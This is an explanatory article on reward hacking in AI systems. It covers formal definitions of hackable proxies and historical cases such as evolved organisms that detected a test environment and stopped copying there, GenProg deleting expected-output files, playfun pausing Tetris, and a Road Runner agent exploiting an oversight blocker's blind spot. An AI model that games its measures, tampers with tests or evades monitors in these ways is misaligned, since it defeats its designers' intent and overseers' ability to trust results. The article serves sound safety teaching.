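# Reward hacking: how AI systems take the shortest route to a stated goal, including shutting down

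## Objectives, rewards and shortcuts

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on the measure its designers wrote down without doing what they wanted. In the best-known case, a boat in a video game circled a lagoon collecting points and never finished the race. Other programs have paused the game they were playing, or ended the run early because stopping scored better than carrying on. Known cases range from learning programs of the early 1980s to the language-model agents of 2026.

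A learning algorithm needs a number to increase or decrease, but most of what people want from a machine is hard to express as a number, so the measure is almost always a stand-in, which researchers call a proxy. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) explains the difficulty with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is everything the designer wants: the mug in its new place within a certain time, and nothing broken. The design specification is the formula given to the robot, which might encourage it to keep its distance from other objects and penalise slowness. The revealed specification is what the robot then does, which may be the first sign of an error in the formula. Some proxies work well. Rudner and Toner note that machine learning has made much of its fastest progress on tasks such as image classification, where "misclassify as few of these labelled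 pictures as possible" comes close to "classify any picture correctly".

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Many of the cases come from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. For example, a cleaning robot might be in a room with four pieces of rubbish on the floor. Every minute, its camera takes a picture, and a small program counts the rubbish in the picture and converts the count into a reward.

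The agent is whatever chooses the actions, in this case the robot's control software. Everything else is the environment, including the room, the camera and the counting program. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, complete enough to determine what can happen next. Here it includes where the rubbish lies, how much charge the battery has and whether anything blocks the lens. An action is a move the agent can make in that state, and a policy is the rule that picks the action. A policy can be deterministic, always making the same choice in the same state, or stochastic, choosing by chance with set probabilities. After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number.

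The agent's objective is a high return, meaning the total of the rewards it collects. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step counts as 0.81. Discounting keeps the total finite when a task never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. When a task does end, one run from a starting state to the finish is called an episode, and the state that ends it is called a terminal state.

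By convention, a terminal state has a value of zero. Textbooks model it as a state that leads only to itself and gives no reward. Designers can easily overlook that zero is a good result for an agent that can otherwise expect only penalties, and a poor one for an agent that can expect bonuses.

### Three families of shortcut

Suppose the robot receives −1 each minute for every piece of rubbish in the picture, over a five-minute episode with no discounting. If it does its job, it carries one piece a minute to the bin. The camera records three pieces, then two, one, none and none, for a return of −6. Pushing two pieces a minute behind the sofa instead gives −2. If the robot switches itself off before the first picture, the episode ends and the return is 0. Covering the lens with a cloth also gives 0. The table adds a second scoring rule, which gives +1 for every picture with no rubbish in it.

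| What the robot does | Return at −1 per piece in the picture | Return at +1 per clear picture | Pieces in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the rubbish to the bin | −6 | 2 | 4 |
| Pushes it behind the sofa | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Covers the camera | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Under the penalty rule, all three shortcuts score better than actually cleaning the room. Hiding the rubbish exploits a gap in the scoring, because the robot actually moves the rubbish but the rule doesn't count what is behind the sofa. Switching off ends the process that produces the score, and pausing that process would be the same kind of shortcut. Covering the camera changes the measurement without changing the room.

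Covering the camera ranks first under both rules, while switching off drops from joint first to last when bonuses replace penalties. A scoring rule that favours ending the episode early has a termination bias, and one that favours prolonging it has a survival bias. Changing the sign of the rewards can turn one bias into the other, but it doesn't remove the incentive to cover the camera with a cloth.

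The invented robot resembles the office-cleaning robot in Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. If the robot's reward depends on an office free of messes, they suggested, it might disable its own vision, cover the messes with something opaque, or hide from people who could point out new ones. If it earns a reward for each mess it cleans, it might make more. They traced such behaviour to general causes rather than to the carelessness of individual designers. One is that the robot knows the office only through imperfect sensors, so its reward has to depend on what it senses. Another is that some physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough freedom of action can reach that device. They also considered possible remedies and found flaws in them. A cap on the maximum reward, for example, blocks rare strategies with enormous payoffs, but a robot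 can still benefit from disabling its vision without exceeding the cap.

### Four terms that overlap

Amodei and colleagues used the term "reward hacking" for any clever and easy solution that formally maximises the objective but perverts its intent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine learning research, includes a clear case from the strategy game StarCraft II. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues rewarded a team of agents for damage to enemy units and counted lost shield points as damage. Units of one enemy race regrow their shields. The agents learned to hold back when they could have destroyed such a unit, wait for its shield to recover, and shoot the shield down again.

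Specification gaming is a wider term than reward hacking because it isn't limited to reinforcement learning. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In the paper's main example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. A better rule would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Leaving out any of these conditions allows a degenerate solution, one that meets the objective in some trivial way.

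Reward tampering is a narrower term, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, reserve for inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, excluding mere gaming of a reward function. The agent may interfere with the function that computes the reward or with the information that reaches it. In one of their hypothetical examples, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own and installs a reward function that always returns the maximum. Covering the camera tampers with the information instead, since the counting program still works correctly on a black picture.

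Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward has no flaw. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded only for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a second player, the expert, always took the right route, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong route, the agent followed that too. It steered competently around the obstacles but collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe its past rewards. It had learned to follow its partner rather than to visit the spheres in order.

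Shah and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralisation only if the system keeps the abilities it would need for the intended task. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is an ordinary failure to generalise. This failure also lowered the score far less than following the anti-expert does, since an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with a score of 0 or 1.

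Researchers disagree about the boundaries between these terms, especially for tampering. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats tampering as a special case of reward hacking and calls the line between tampering and gaming somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise every form of tampering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents tampering as a possible kind of goal misgeneralisation. The choice of label matters most when researchers count cases. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, lists four behaviours that are all called reward hacking: exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible tests, manipulating the computer that runs the task, and neglecting whatever isn't measured. The survey warns against pooling them into a single rate.

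### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the return that policy π can expect under the proxy, and J₂(π) for its expected return under the true reward, the one that captures what the designer wants. The pair of reward functions is hackable if the set of available policies contains two, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

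A proxy and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. Suppose the cleaning robot's true reward is one point for each piece of rubbish in the bin, and its proxy is the penalty rule. Carrying the rubbish out has a proxy return of −6 and a true return of 4, while covering the camera returns 0 on both. Switching from carrying to covering raises the proxy return by six points and lowers the true return by four, so the pair is hackable.

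A proxy reward can be incomplete and still be unhackable, meaning that it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Skalse and colleagues imagine a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and is truly worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 but is truly worth 2. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as each policy is a fixed list of rooms. A proxy can also be unhackable when it ignores differences in value. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

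This safety disappears once the robot can choose its actions at random. Under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a robot that cleans only the attic averages a proxy reward of 1 a day and a true reward of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days in ten averages a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. Switching from the second robot to the first therefore raises the proxy reward by 0.1 but lowers the true reward by 0.9, almost half.

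Skalse and colleagues proved that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, a proxy reward and the true reward are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. Their abstract mentions only the second case, but the theorem includes both.

The proof is simplest when policies can remember the past. Suppose two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable. Then one policy is best under both, and another is worst under both. Suppose the agent tosses a weighted coin at the start, following the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, both returns rise continuously from their minimum to their maximum, so any policy π has the same return as one such mixture under the first reward function and as one under the second. If the two mixtures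 had different weights, a mixture with a weight halfway between them would have a higher return than π under one function and a lower return under the other, so the pair would be hackable. The weights must therefore be equal for every π, which means that the two functions rank all policies alike. For policies without memory, the proof instead uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state.

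The theorem still holds when the policies are restricted to all those within some small margin of the best, or to all those that are nearly deterministic. Any finite set of policies with differing behaviour does allow a non-trivial unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward. But in a later summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse attributes this exception to the possibility of changing a reward function very slightly, and expects it to have little practical use.

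The theorem proves that a bad pair of policies exists. It does not establish whether training would move a particular system from the better policy to the worse one, or how much would be lost if it did. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition is also symmetric, so it includes pairs that are no cause for concern. A robot that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would have a low proxy return and a very high true return, but no one expects a robot to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. As evidence of what happens in practice, Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect proxies for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

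Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the strict condition too restrictive to separate good proxies from bad ones. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under a base policy, such as the way people ordinarily drive. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces less true reward than the base policy does. In their traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true reward depends on total commuting time. The two are correlated under normal driving, but the correlation breaks down when a learning algorithm strongly optimises speed alone.

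The strict version is still used, for instance in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). The strict version suits a designer who wants a guarantee before training starts, while Laidlaw and colleagues' version suits someone who already has a trained system and a baseline to compare it with, though they still need some way to measure the true reward.

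## 1983–2013: programs that paused, crashed or emptied the test

Researchers ran into reward hacking decades before anyone defined it. An early case occurred in Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat built to discover new heuristics, or rules of thumb. Eurisko rated each heuristic by how much it had contributed to useful discoveries. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list that Victoria Krakovna started in 2018, one heuristic collected points by falsely entering its own name as the author of high-value items. This worked because the rating depended on the recorded author, whether or not the record was true.

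According to the same list, Eurisko won the Trillion Credit Squadron competition two years in a row. Entrants had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet, and Eurisko exploited loopholes in the rules, for example by buying a very large number of ships that couldn't move or defend themselves. Lenat wanted to win, so this was a shortcut only from the rule-writers' point of view. Both entries link to the same 1984 article by a writer named Johnson, so the evidence for Eurisko is thinner than for most of the later cases, where the researchers gave their own accounts.

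### Creatures that fell over and organisms that played dead

Many of the other early cases come from evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms start with random candidates and score each one with a formula called a fitness function. They then copy the best candidates with small random changes and repeat the process for many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from people who ran these experiments, including Karl Sims.

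In 1994 Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with a small neural network to drive the joints. The fitness function was a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or a snake-like crawl, but the creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over. Some added a somersault to travel further. Falling scored well because the centre of a toppling tower moves sideways by about half the tower's height. A 20-metre tower would average roughly 1 metre per second over the run, and one twice as tall would score twice as much. Growing taller also takes no coordination between joints. Sims prevented this by giving each creature time to settle before the measurement began.

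The swimming creatures instead exploited the simulator, which calculated motion in small steps and built up errors when something moved fast. Creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts gained energy from these errors and swam at unrealistic speeds.

Peter Krcah later tried to evolve creatures that jump. His first fitness function was the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some creatures scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures with a heavy "head" on a long thin pole then scored almost ten times as high. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. Krcah discovered the trick only when he watched them.

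The case of the organisms that "played dead" comes from Charles Ofria, who worked with Avida, a platform on which self-copying computer programs, or digital organisms, compete for computing time. *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* explains that organisms receive more time, and so tend to copy themselves faster, if they can perform logical operations the experimenter has chosen, such as AND. Ofria was working on a study that Wilke and colleagues published in 2001. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* summarises the study's finding that slower but more robust organisms can outcompete faster ones when mutation rates are high.

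To isolate the effect of robustness, Ofria tried to stop the organisms from getting faster. After each mutation, the system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed flat at first and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Suppose a parent copies itself at a rate of 1 and its mutant offspring at 1.2. The system would delete the mutant if it copied normally in the test, but a mutant that stops copying there has a measured rate of 0, so it passes and returns to the population, where it copies itself at 1.2.

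Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one. The organisms kept getting faster, because some now performed the rewarded operations only some of the time. An organism that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and about half of its kind then copied themselves faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. Lehman and colleagues published Ofria's account 17 years after the study.

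### Crashing a game to avoid losing it

In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen taught a graduate course at the University of Texas at Austin that ended in a tournament of five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. One student entry was an evolved neural network that could name squares extremely far away. Evolution favoured networks that opened with such a move, even though it was illegal. The opposing programs expanded their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

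Salge, Lipski and colleagues (2008), in *Using Genetically Optimized Artificial Intelligence to improve Gameplaying Fun for Strategical Games*, looked for flaws of this kind in *Rise of Atlantis*, a turn-based strategy game they were developing. They wanted evolved computer players to do some of the work of human testers. Their algorithm paired players at random and deleted the loser of each match until a population of 128 had shrunk to 32, then refilled the population by combining and mutating the survivors. It had no separate measure of good play, so a player's genes survived as long as it didn't lose.

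Three quarters of each generation faced deletion, so a player about to lose benefited from a match that never finished. Several players evolved ways to crash the game. In the crash that Salge and colleagues found most memorable, a player starved one of its heroes almost to death, which made the hero less effective at everything, and then sent it to hire troops. The number of recruits depended on the hero's effectiveness, so the new unit could contain zero people. When that unit lost a person, its size became −1, and the game removed a unit only when its size reached exactly zero. These "zombie units" produced food and gold every turn, could not die, and crashed the game when it tried to simulate a battle.

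Salge and colleagues welcomed such finds because human testers instinctively avoid starving their own heroes. They compared three designs for the computer players. The simplest, in which every unit followed basic drives such as hunger and fear, was the best at finding bugs because it ran fastest and played the most games.

### GenProg and the empty list

GenProg, a program that repairs other programs, deleted the answers it was supposed to match. It takes a faulty program and a set of tests, some of which the program fails, and evolves altered versions by inserting, deleting and swapping lines of code. Versions that pass more tests produce more offspring. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a conference talk by one of GenProg's creators, described what happened when the tests were weak.

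One of GenProg's first tasks was to repair a small web server called nullhttpd. An attacker could exploit the way it handled POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. Five tests covered the server's normal functions, such as delivering its home page, but none required POST to work. GenProg removed POST altogether. When the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a high-quality repair.

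MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. A list passes such a test if no item is larger than the one after it:

x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ

GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. An empty list has no items to compare, so it passed the tests automatically. The tests didn't check that the output contained the same items as the input, a condition most people would take for granted.

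In another experiment, the tests compared a program's output with the correct output, which was stored in a file. GenProg's solution deleted the file and printed nothing. Lehman and colleagues add that the scoring code gave full marks when the file was missing, so one candidate's deletion disabled the test for the whole population and gave the other programs perfect scores too. The researchers saw many perfect scores appear at once, from programs that were clearly still broken.

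Some of Weimer's other examples also involve ending or stalling the process. The researchers limited each candidate's processor time to catch programs stuck in endless loops, but GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time. When GenProg was repairing the programming language PHP, two layers of the test software encoded errors differently, so a program that always crashed registered as a pass. Other candidates did damage with no obvious benefit to their scores. One kind sent the developers so much email that Amazon's cloud service warned them they looked like spammers.

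Weimer suggested asking whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass a given test. For example, a program that does nothing passes a test that only requires it to finish within ten seconds. He also proposed that the quality of a repair is the lower of the quality of the repair technique and the quality of the tests. By that rule, a better search algorithm can't make up for a bad test. GenProg did fix real bugs, and *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes its main contribution as showing that a program could generate useful patches automatically.

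### PlayFun and the paused game of Tetris

In 2013 a program by Tom Murphy paused a game of Tetris just before losing and never resumed it. Murphy described the program in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013), which he wrote for a humorous conference on 1 April, but the work was real. One part, learnfun, derives an objective from a short recording of a person playing a Nintendo Entertainment System game. The other, playfun, searches for button presses that advance the objective. Neither part contains the rules of any game.

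The console has 2,048 bytes of main memory, and each byte holds a number from 0 to 255. In *Super Mario Bros.*, one byte stores the number of lives, another the world and another the level. Murphy assumed that winning always means that some values go up. A single byte often isn't enough, because the level number falls from 4 to 1 when Mario moves from World 1-4 to World 2-1. Murphy therefore compared several bytes in order of importance, as a dictionary compares letters. For a world w and a level ℓ:

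(w₁, ℓ₁) < (w₂, ℓ₂) if w₁ < w₂, or if w₁ = w₂ and ℓ₁ < ℓ₂.

Learnfun builds longer lists of bytes on the same principle. It begins with an empty list, which ranks every moment of the recording equally. Across all pairs of consecutive moments that are still tied, it finds the bytes whose values never fall from the first moment to the second and rise in at least one pair. It adds one of these bytes at random to the end of the list and repeats until no byte qualifies. The finished list never decreases over the stretch of recording it came from.

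Because a single list may track something useless, learnfun makes many, some from the whole recording and others from parts of it. Each list's weight is its relative level at the end of the recording minus its level at the start, or zero if the result is negative. A counter that rises throughout the recording therefore counts as strong progress even if it measures time rather than score, and Murphy noticed that some of the objectives learned from Tetris appeared to contain such counters.

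Playfun then has to choose which buttons to press, 60 times a second, from 256 combinations. When Murphy had it pick the best combination one frame at a time, Mario at best twitched on the spot. The later version reuses ten-frame sequences from the recording and looks ahead with an emulator, a software copy of the console that can save its state and return to it. Each round has four steps:

1. Playfun keeps 40 possible "futures", sequences of button presses that last from about one second to 13 seconds.
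2. It takes the first ten frames of these futures as candidates for the next move, adding random sequences if there are fewer than 40.
3. It runs each candidate in the emulator, follows it with every one of the futures, and checks which objectives have risen by the end.
4. It commits to the candidate with the best optimistic score, which is based on the futures where objectives go up. It then replaces the worst futures and starts again.

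With 40 candidates and 40 futures, playfun compares up to 1,600 continuations for each sixth of a second of play. On a fast desktop computer, an hour of searching produced about 16 seconds of gameplay.

Playfun was terrible at Tetris. It stacked pieces as quickly as it could because each one earned a few points, and it never completed a line. Eventually the stack grew so high that the next piece would end the game. Every candidate that kept playing then led to a loss within seconds, but pressing Start froze the game with its score intact. Suppose counters with a total weight of 2 keep running during a pause, and no counter rises after a loss. Each future that stays paused then adds 2 to the candidate's score, and each future that plays on adds 0. In the next round the game is already paused, and staying paused still scores higher because unpausing leads to a loss. The objective has no penalty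 for delay, so playfun leaves the game paused.

Murphy doesn't analyse the Tetris pause in this detail, but he gives a similar explanation for pausing in another game, *Bubble Bobble*. He suggests that paused states probably look like modest progress because values such as the position in the music keep advancing. He had seen related behaviour while developing playfun, when all the futures it was considering sometimes came to consist of pressing no buttons. Playfun could press Start only because Murphy had pressed it to get through the menus while recording.

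In *Bubble Bobble*, playfun paused only temporarily because, unlike in *Tetris*, there was a good future to find. When Bub was in trouble on his last life, playfun paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, while it discarded one set of futures after another. It then found a good one by chance, resumed the game and killed three monsters in quick succession.

Earlier in the same game, playfun had repeatedly let Bub die, and it played carefully only on his last life. A dead character soon reappears in the corner of the screen, and Murphy describes dying as a fast way of "warping to the corner". He gives more reasons for a similar death in *Super Mario Bros.*, where Mario jumped into an easy pit. Lives weren't part of the objective, restarting one screen back lost little progress, and the other futures probably weren't making much progress. The length of the futures matters too, because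 one that stops before the character reappears doesn't include the loss from dying.

### From funny stories to a pattern

Murphy called his worst results "hilarious garbage", and many researchers at the time saw such behaviour similarly. Lehman and colleagues write that people usually treated these cases as obstacles, fixed the bug and moved on. The stories circulated as jokes in talks and laboratories but rarely appeared in print, partly because papers tend to report only the final, successful experiment.

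Researchers had some reason to treat each case as a bug to patch. Sims's creatures learned to walk and swim once he closed the loopholes, and Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg eventually produced proper repairs in the cases they describe. But patches also failed. Krcah's second measure of jumping was as easy to exploit as his first, and Ofria needed three attempts at a fix. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and his algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next result broke a different law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

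Two collections changed how people saw these stories. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers and chose 32 from 90 submissions. They sorted the anecdotes into four groups. Two groups contain shortcuts, which came from badly specified fitness functions or exploited bugs. The other two contain legitimate solutions that surprised the researchers and results that resemble living things. They also linked the fitness-function cases to AI safety researchers' concerns about reward hacking.

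Krakovna's list began in April 2018 with 30 examples from several older lists, and had about twice as many by 2020. It covers reinforcement learning as well as evolution, including a bicycle that circled its goal and a *Road Runner* player that killed itself to avoid the next level. The same kind of failure recurs across four decades, many tasks and very different search methods, which weakens the argument that any one loophole is easy to close once somebody has found it.

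One objection is that many of the cases depend on simulator bugs, which don't exist in the real world. Krakovna and colleagues reply that the underlying problem is the designer's false assumption, and that people make false assumptions about real systems too. For example, the designers of a traffic-control system might assume that the routing software has no security holes.

Neither collection can show how frequent the behaviour is. People submitted surprising failures, and nobody asked them to report the runs in which an objective worked as intended, so the rate can't be calculated. Lehman and colleagues argue that the number and variety of their examples suggest that surprises are common, but a request sent to a whole research field would bring in plenty of surprising stories even if they occurred in one run out of ten thousand. On the other hand, many cases were never written down, which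 makes the behaviour look rarer. Lehman and colleagues left the question to future work and suggested a survey of researchers.

The collections aren't independent either. Of the 62 entries in one copy of Krakovna's list, 14 credit Lehman and colleagues. The two collections sometimes disagree about details. Both describe a program that scored repeatedly in the arcade game *Q\*bert* by jumping off a ledge and luring an enemy into following it. Lehman and colleagues say the game failed to count the jump as a lost life, whereas according to the list, the points were enough to earn an extra life.

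Murphy's paper comes closer to a count, because he wrote up every game he tried. Playfun paused to put off a loss in two of the seven games, but that rate applies only to one program with one set of learned objectives.

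## 1998–2020: when ending the episode scores best

Playfun paused *Tetris* because its objective had no penalty for delay. Stopping or stalling can also be the best policy in a reinforcement learning task that has no bugs and keeps score accurately. This happens when the scoring rule favors ending the episode early (termination bias) or prolonging it (survival bias), as it did for the cleaning robot that scored better by switching itself off.

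### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose an agent has a return of G over an episode of T steps, and the designer adds the same constant c to the reward for each step. The new return is

G + c + γc + γ²c + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = G + c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step changes the undiscounted return of a T-step episode by cT. The ranking of policies stays the same if every episode has the same length, but if the agent's choices affect T, policies with longer episodes receive the constant more often. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and c = 2, for example, a one-step episode gains 2 and a ten-step episode gains about 13.

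In utility theory, adding the same constant to the value of every outcome never changes a decision. Here the constant is added to the reward at every step until the terminal state, so the total added depends on how long the episode lasts.

In a small example, an agent stands ten steps from a goal worth 5 points. One step away in the other direction is a pit, which ends the episode and gives no points. Each step subtracts 1 point, and there is no discounting. Walking to the goal scores −10 + 5 = −5, while stepping into the pit scores −1, so the best policy is to step into the pit.

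The designer could raise the goal reward g. Finishing scores higher than the pit if −10 + g > −1, so g must be above 9. Alternatively, the designer could add a penalty p for the pit. Finishing then scores higher if −1 − p < −5, so p must be above 4. The designer could also add a constant to make the penalty for each step smaller, but the table shows that the size of the constant matters.

| What the agent does | Each step costs 1 | After adding 0.5 per step | After adding 2 per step |
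|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the goal | −5 | 0 | 15 |
| Steps into the pit | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Wanders for 100 steps | −100 | −50 | 100 |

Walking straight to the goal is the best policy only if the added constant is between 4/9 and 1. Below 4/9, entering the pit scores better. Above 1, every step earns points, so the agent can always score more by arriving later. With a constant of 2, an agent that never finishes accumulates points without limit.

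Discounting doesn't remove the problem. With γ = 0.99, wandering forever at 1 point per step is worth 100, and walking straight to the goal is worth about 14. The goal reward would have to exceed 99 to make finishing worthwhile. The original scoring rule has a termination bias and the last one has a survival bias, although the goal, the pit and the distances are the same. A 2016 theorem shows that the sign of the rewards has the same effect on idealised agents with unlimited computing power.

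### The circling bicycle and the looping boat

An agent rewarded only at a distant goal may almost never reach it by trial and error, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm wanted a simulated cyclist to balance and then ride to a goal.

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?", Randløv, 1998) describes the balancing stage. At each moment the agent received the tilt of the bicycle, the angle of the handlebars and how fast both were changing. It could turn the handlebars or shift its weight, and its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. On average it fell about 500 times before it learned to stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

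In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. In Krakovna's list of examples, the circles are around the goal instead.

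Half of each circle led towards the goal and earned reward, and the other half carried no penalty. If the reward had been one point per metre of progress towards a distant goal, a circle with a radius of 50 metres would have earned 100 points per lap. Klassen gives a simpler example in slides named after the 1999 paper they explain. An agent moves along a row of positions, losing 1 point per move, and receives 100 at the goal on the right. The designer adds 3 points for every move to the right. Moving right now gains 2 points and moving left loses 1, so going back and forth gains a point every two moves. With enough time, this earns more than going to the goal.

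OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a similar case, except that the game's makers had already chosen the rewards. An agent played *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race and had included the game in an internal benchmark.

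The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It turned in a large circle, timing its movements to hit each target just as the target reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20% more on average than human players. Finishing the race would have stopped it from earning more points this way.

*Specification Gaming Examples* lists other agents that had the same incentive to stay in a rewarding situation. A soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball learned to vibrate against it as fast as possible. A simulated pancake-making robot threw its pancake as high as it could, which maximised the time before it hit the ground.

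### Dying in order to repeat a level

In the Atari game *Road Runner*, the player eats birdseed and tries to avoid the Coyote. Some agents learn to let the Coyote kill them at a precise moment on Level 1. According to *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), dying makes the agent repeat part of Level 1, where it earns more points than on Level 2. Krakovna's list instead describes the agent as dying to avoid losing in Level 2.

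Losing a life returns the agent to an earlier part of the game without ending it, so this case resembles the circling bicycle more than the pit. Dying isn't the best possible policy, and Saunders and colleagues call it a local optimum that a human player would never be stuck in. Level 2 takes a long time to master, and until then the agent scores higher by repeating Level 1.

Saunders and colleagues wanted an agent that never died on Level 1. In one experiment, they made the penalty for dying much larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode. This was the same remedy as the penalty for the pit, and it should have made the exploit worthless. The agent died much less often than with no oversight, but its death rate did not appear to be falling to zero.

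The researchers studied why such penalties fail in another game, *Pong*, where they had forbidden the agent to move its paddle near the bottom of the screen. A trained agent still tried to do so in about 12 of every 1,000 episodes. When the researchers stopped it from learning further, the figure fell to about 3. They concluded that the agent kept forgetting how bad the forbidden move was and had to try it again to relearn this. So even if a penalty ranks the policies correctly, training may not find and keep the best one.

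Their main method was to block fatal moves. A person did this for 4.5 hours, and then a neural network trained on those interventions took over. An early version worked well in *Road Runner* until the agent had played about 16 million frames. The agent then learned to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The network failed to block this, presumably because the position looked unlike the others.

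The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the blocker network's training data and retrained it. Deaths fell from about one in 500 frames to one in 10,000, compared with one in 200 for an agent with no oversight. The blocker made the exploit much rarer, but the agent's random exploration had also, in effect, searched for the blocker's mistakes.

Designers can also use survival bias deliberately. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) considers an agent that can be stopped by an observer, such as a passenger in a self-driving car. Bad behaviour adds to a running total that the agent can't see, and a higher total makes a stop more likely. The agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and nothing after a stop, so it has a reason to learn what the passenger dislikes. In tests on driving and simple arcade games, the paper's method did better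 than alternatives that added a direct penalty for each stop. The method relies on the rewards being positive. If a designer subtracted 2 from each one, they would all be negative, and the agent would score higher by getting the passenger to stop it.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add guidance without creating profitable loops. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

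F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without discounting, the agent gains reward when it moves to a position with higher potential and loses the same amount when it moves back. In Klassen's example, the positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 from left to right. A move to the right now earns −1 + 3 = 2 points, and a move to the left loses 1 + 3 = 4. A move to the right and back therefore loses 2 points in total, as it did before the designer added the potentials.

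The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. If the agent starts in s₀ and ends in s_T, the extra rewards add up to

F₁ + γF₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_T = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

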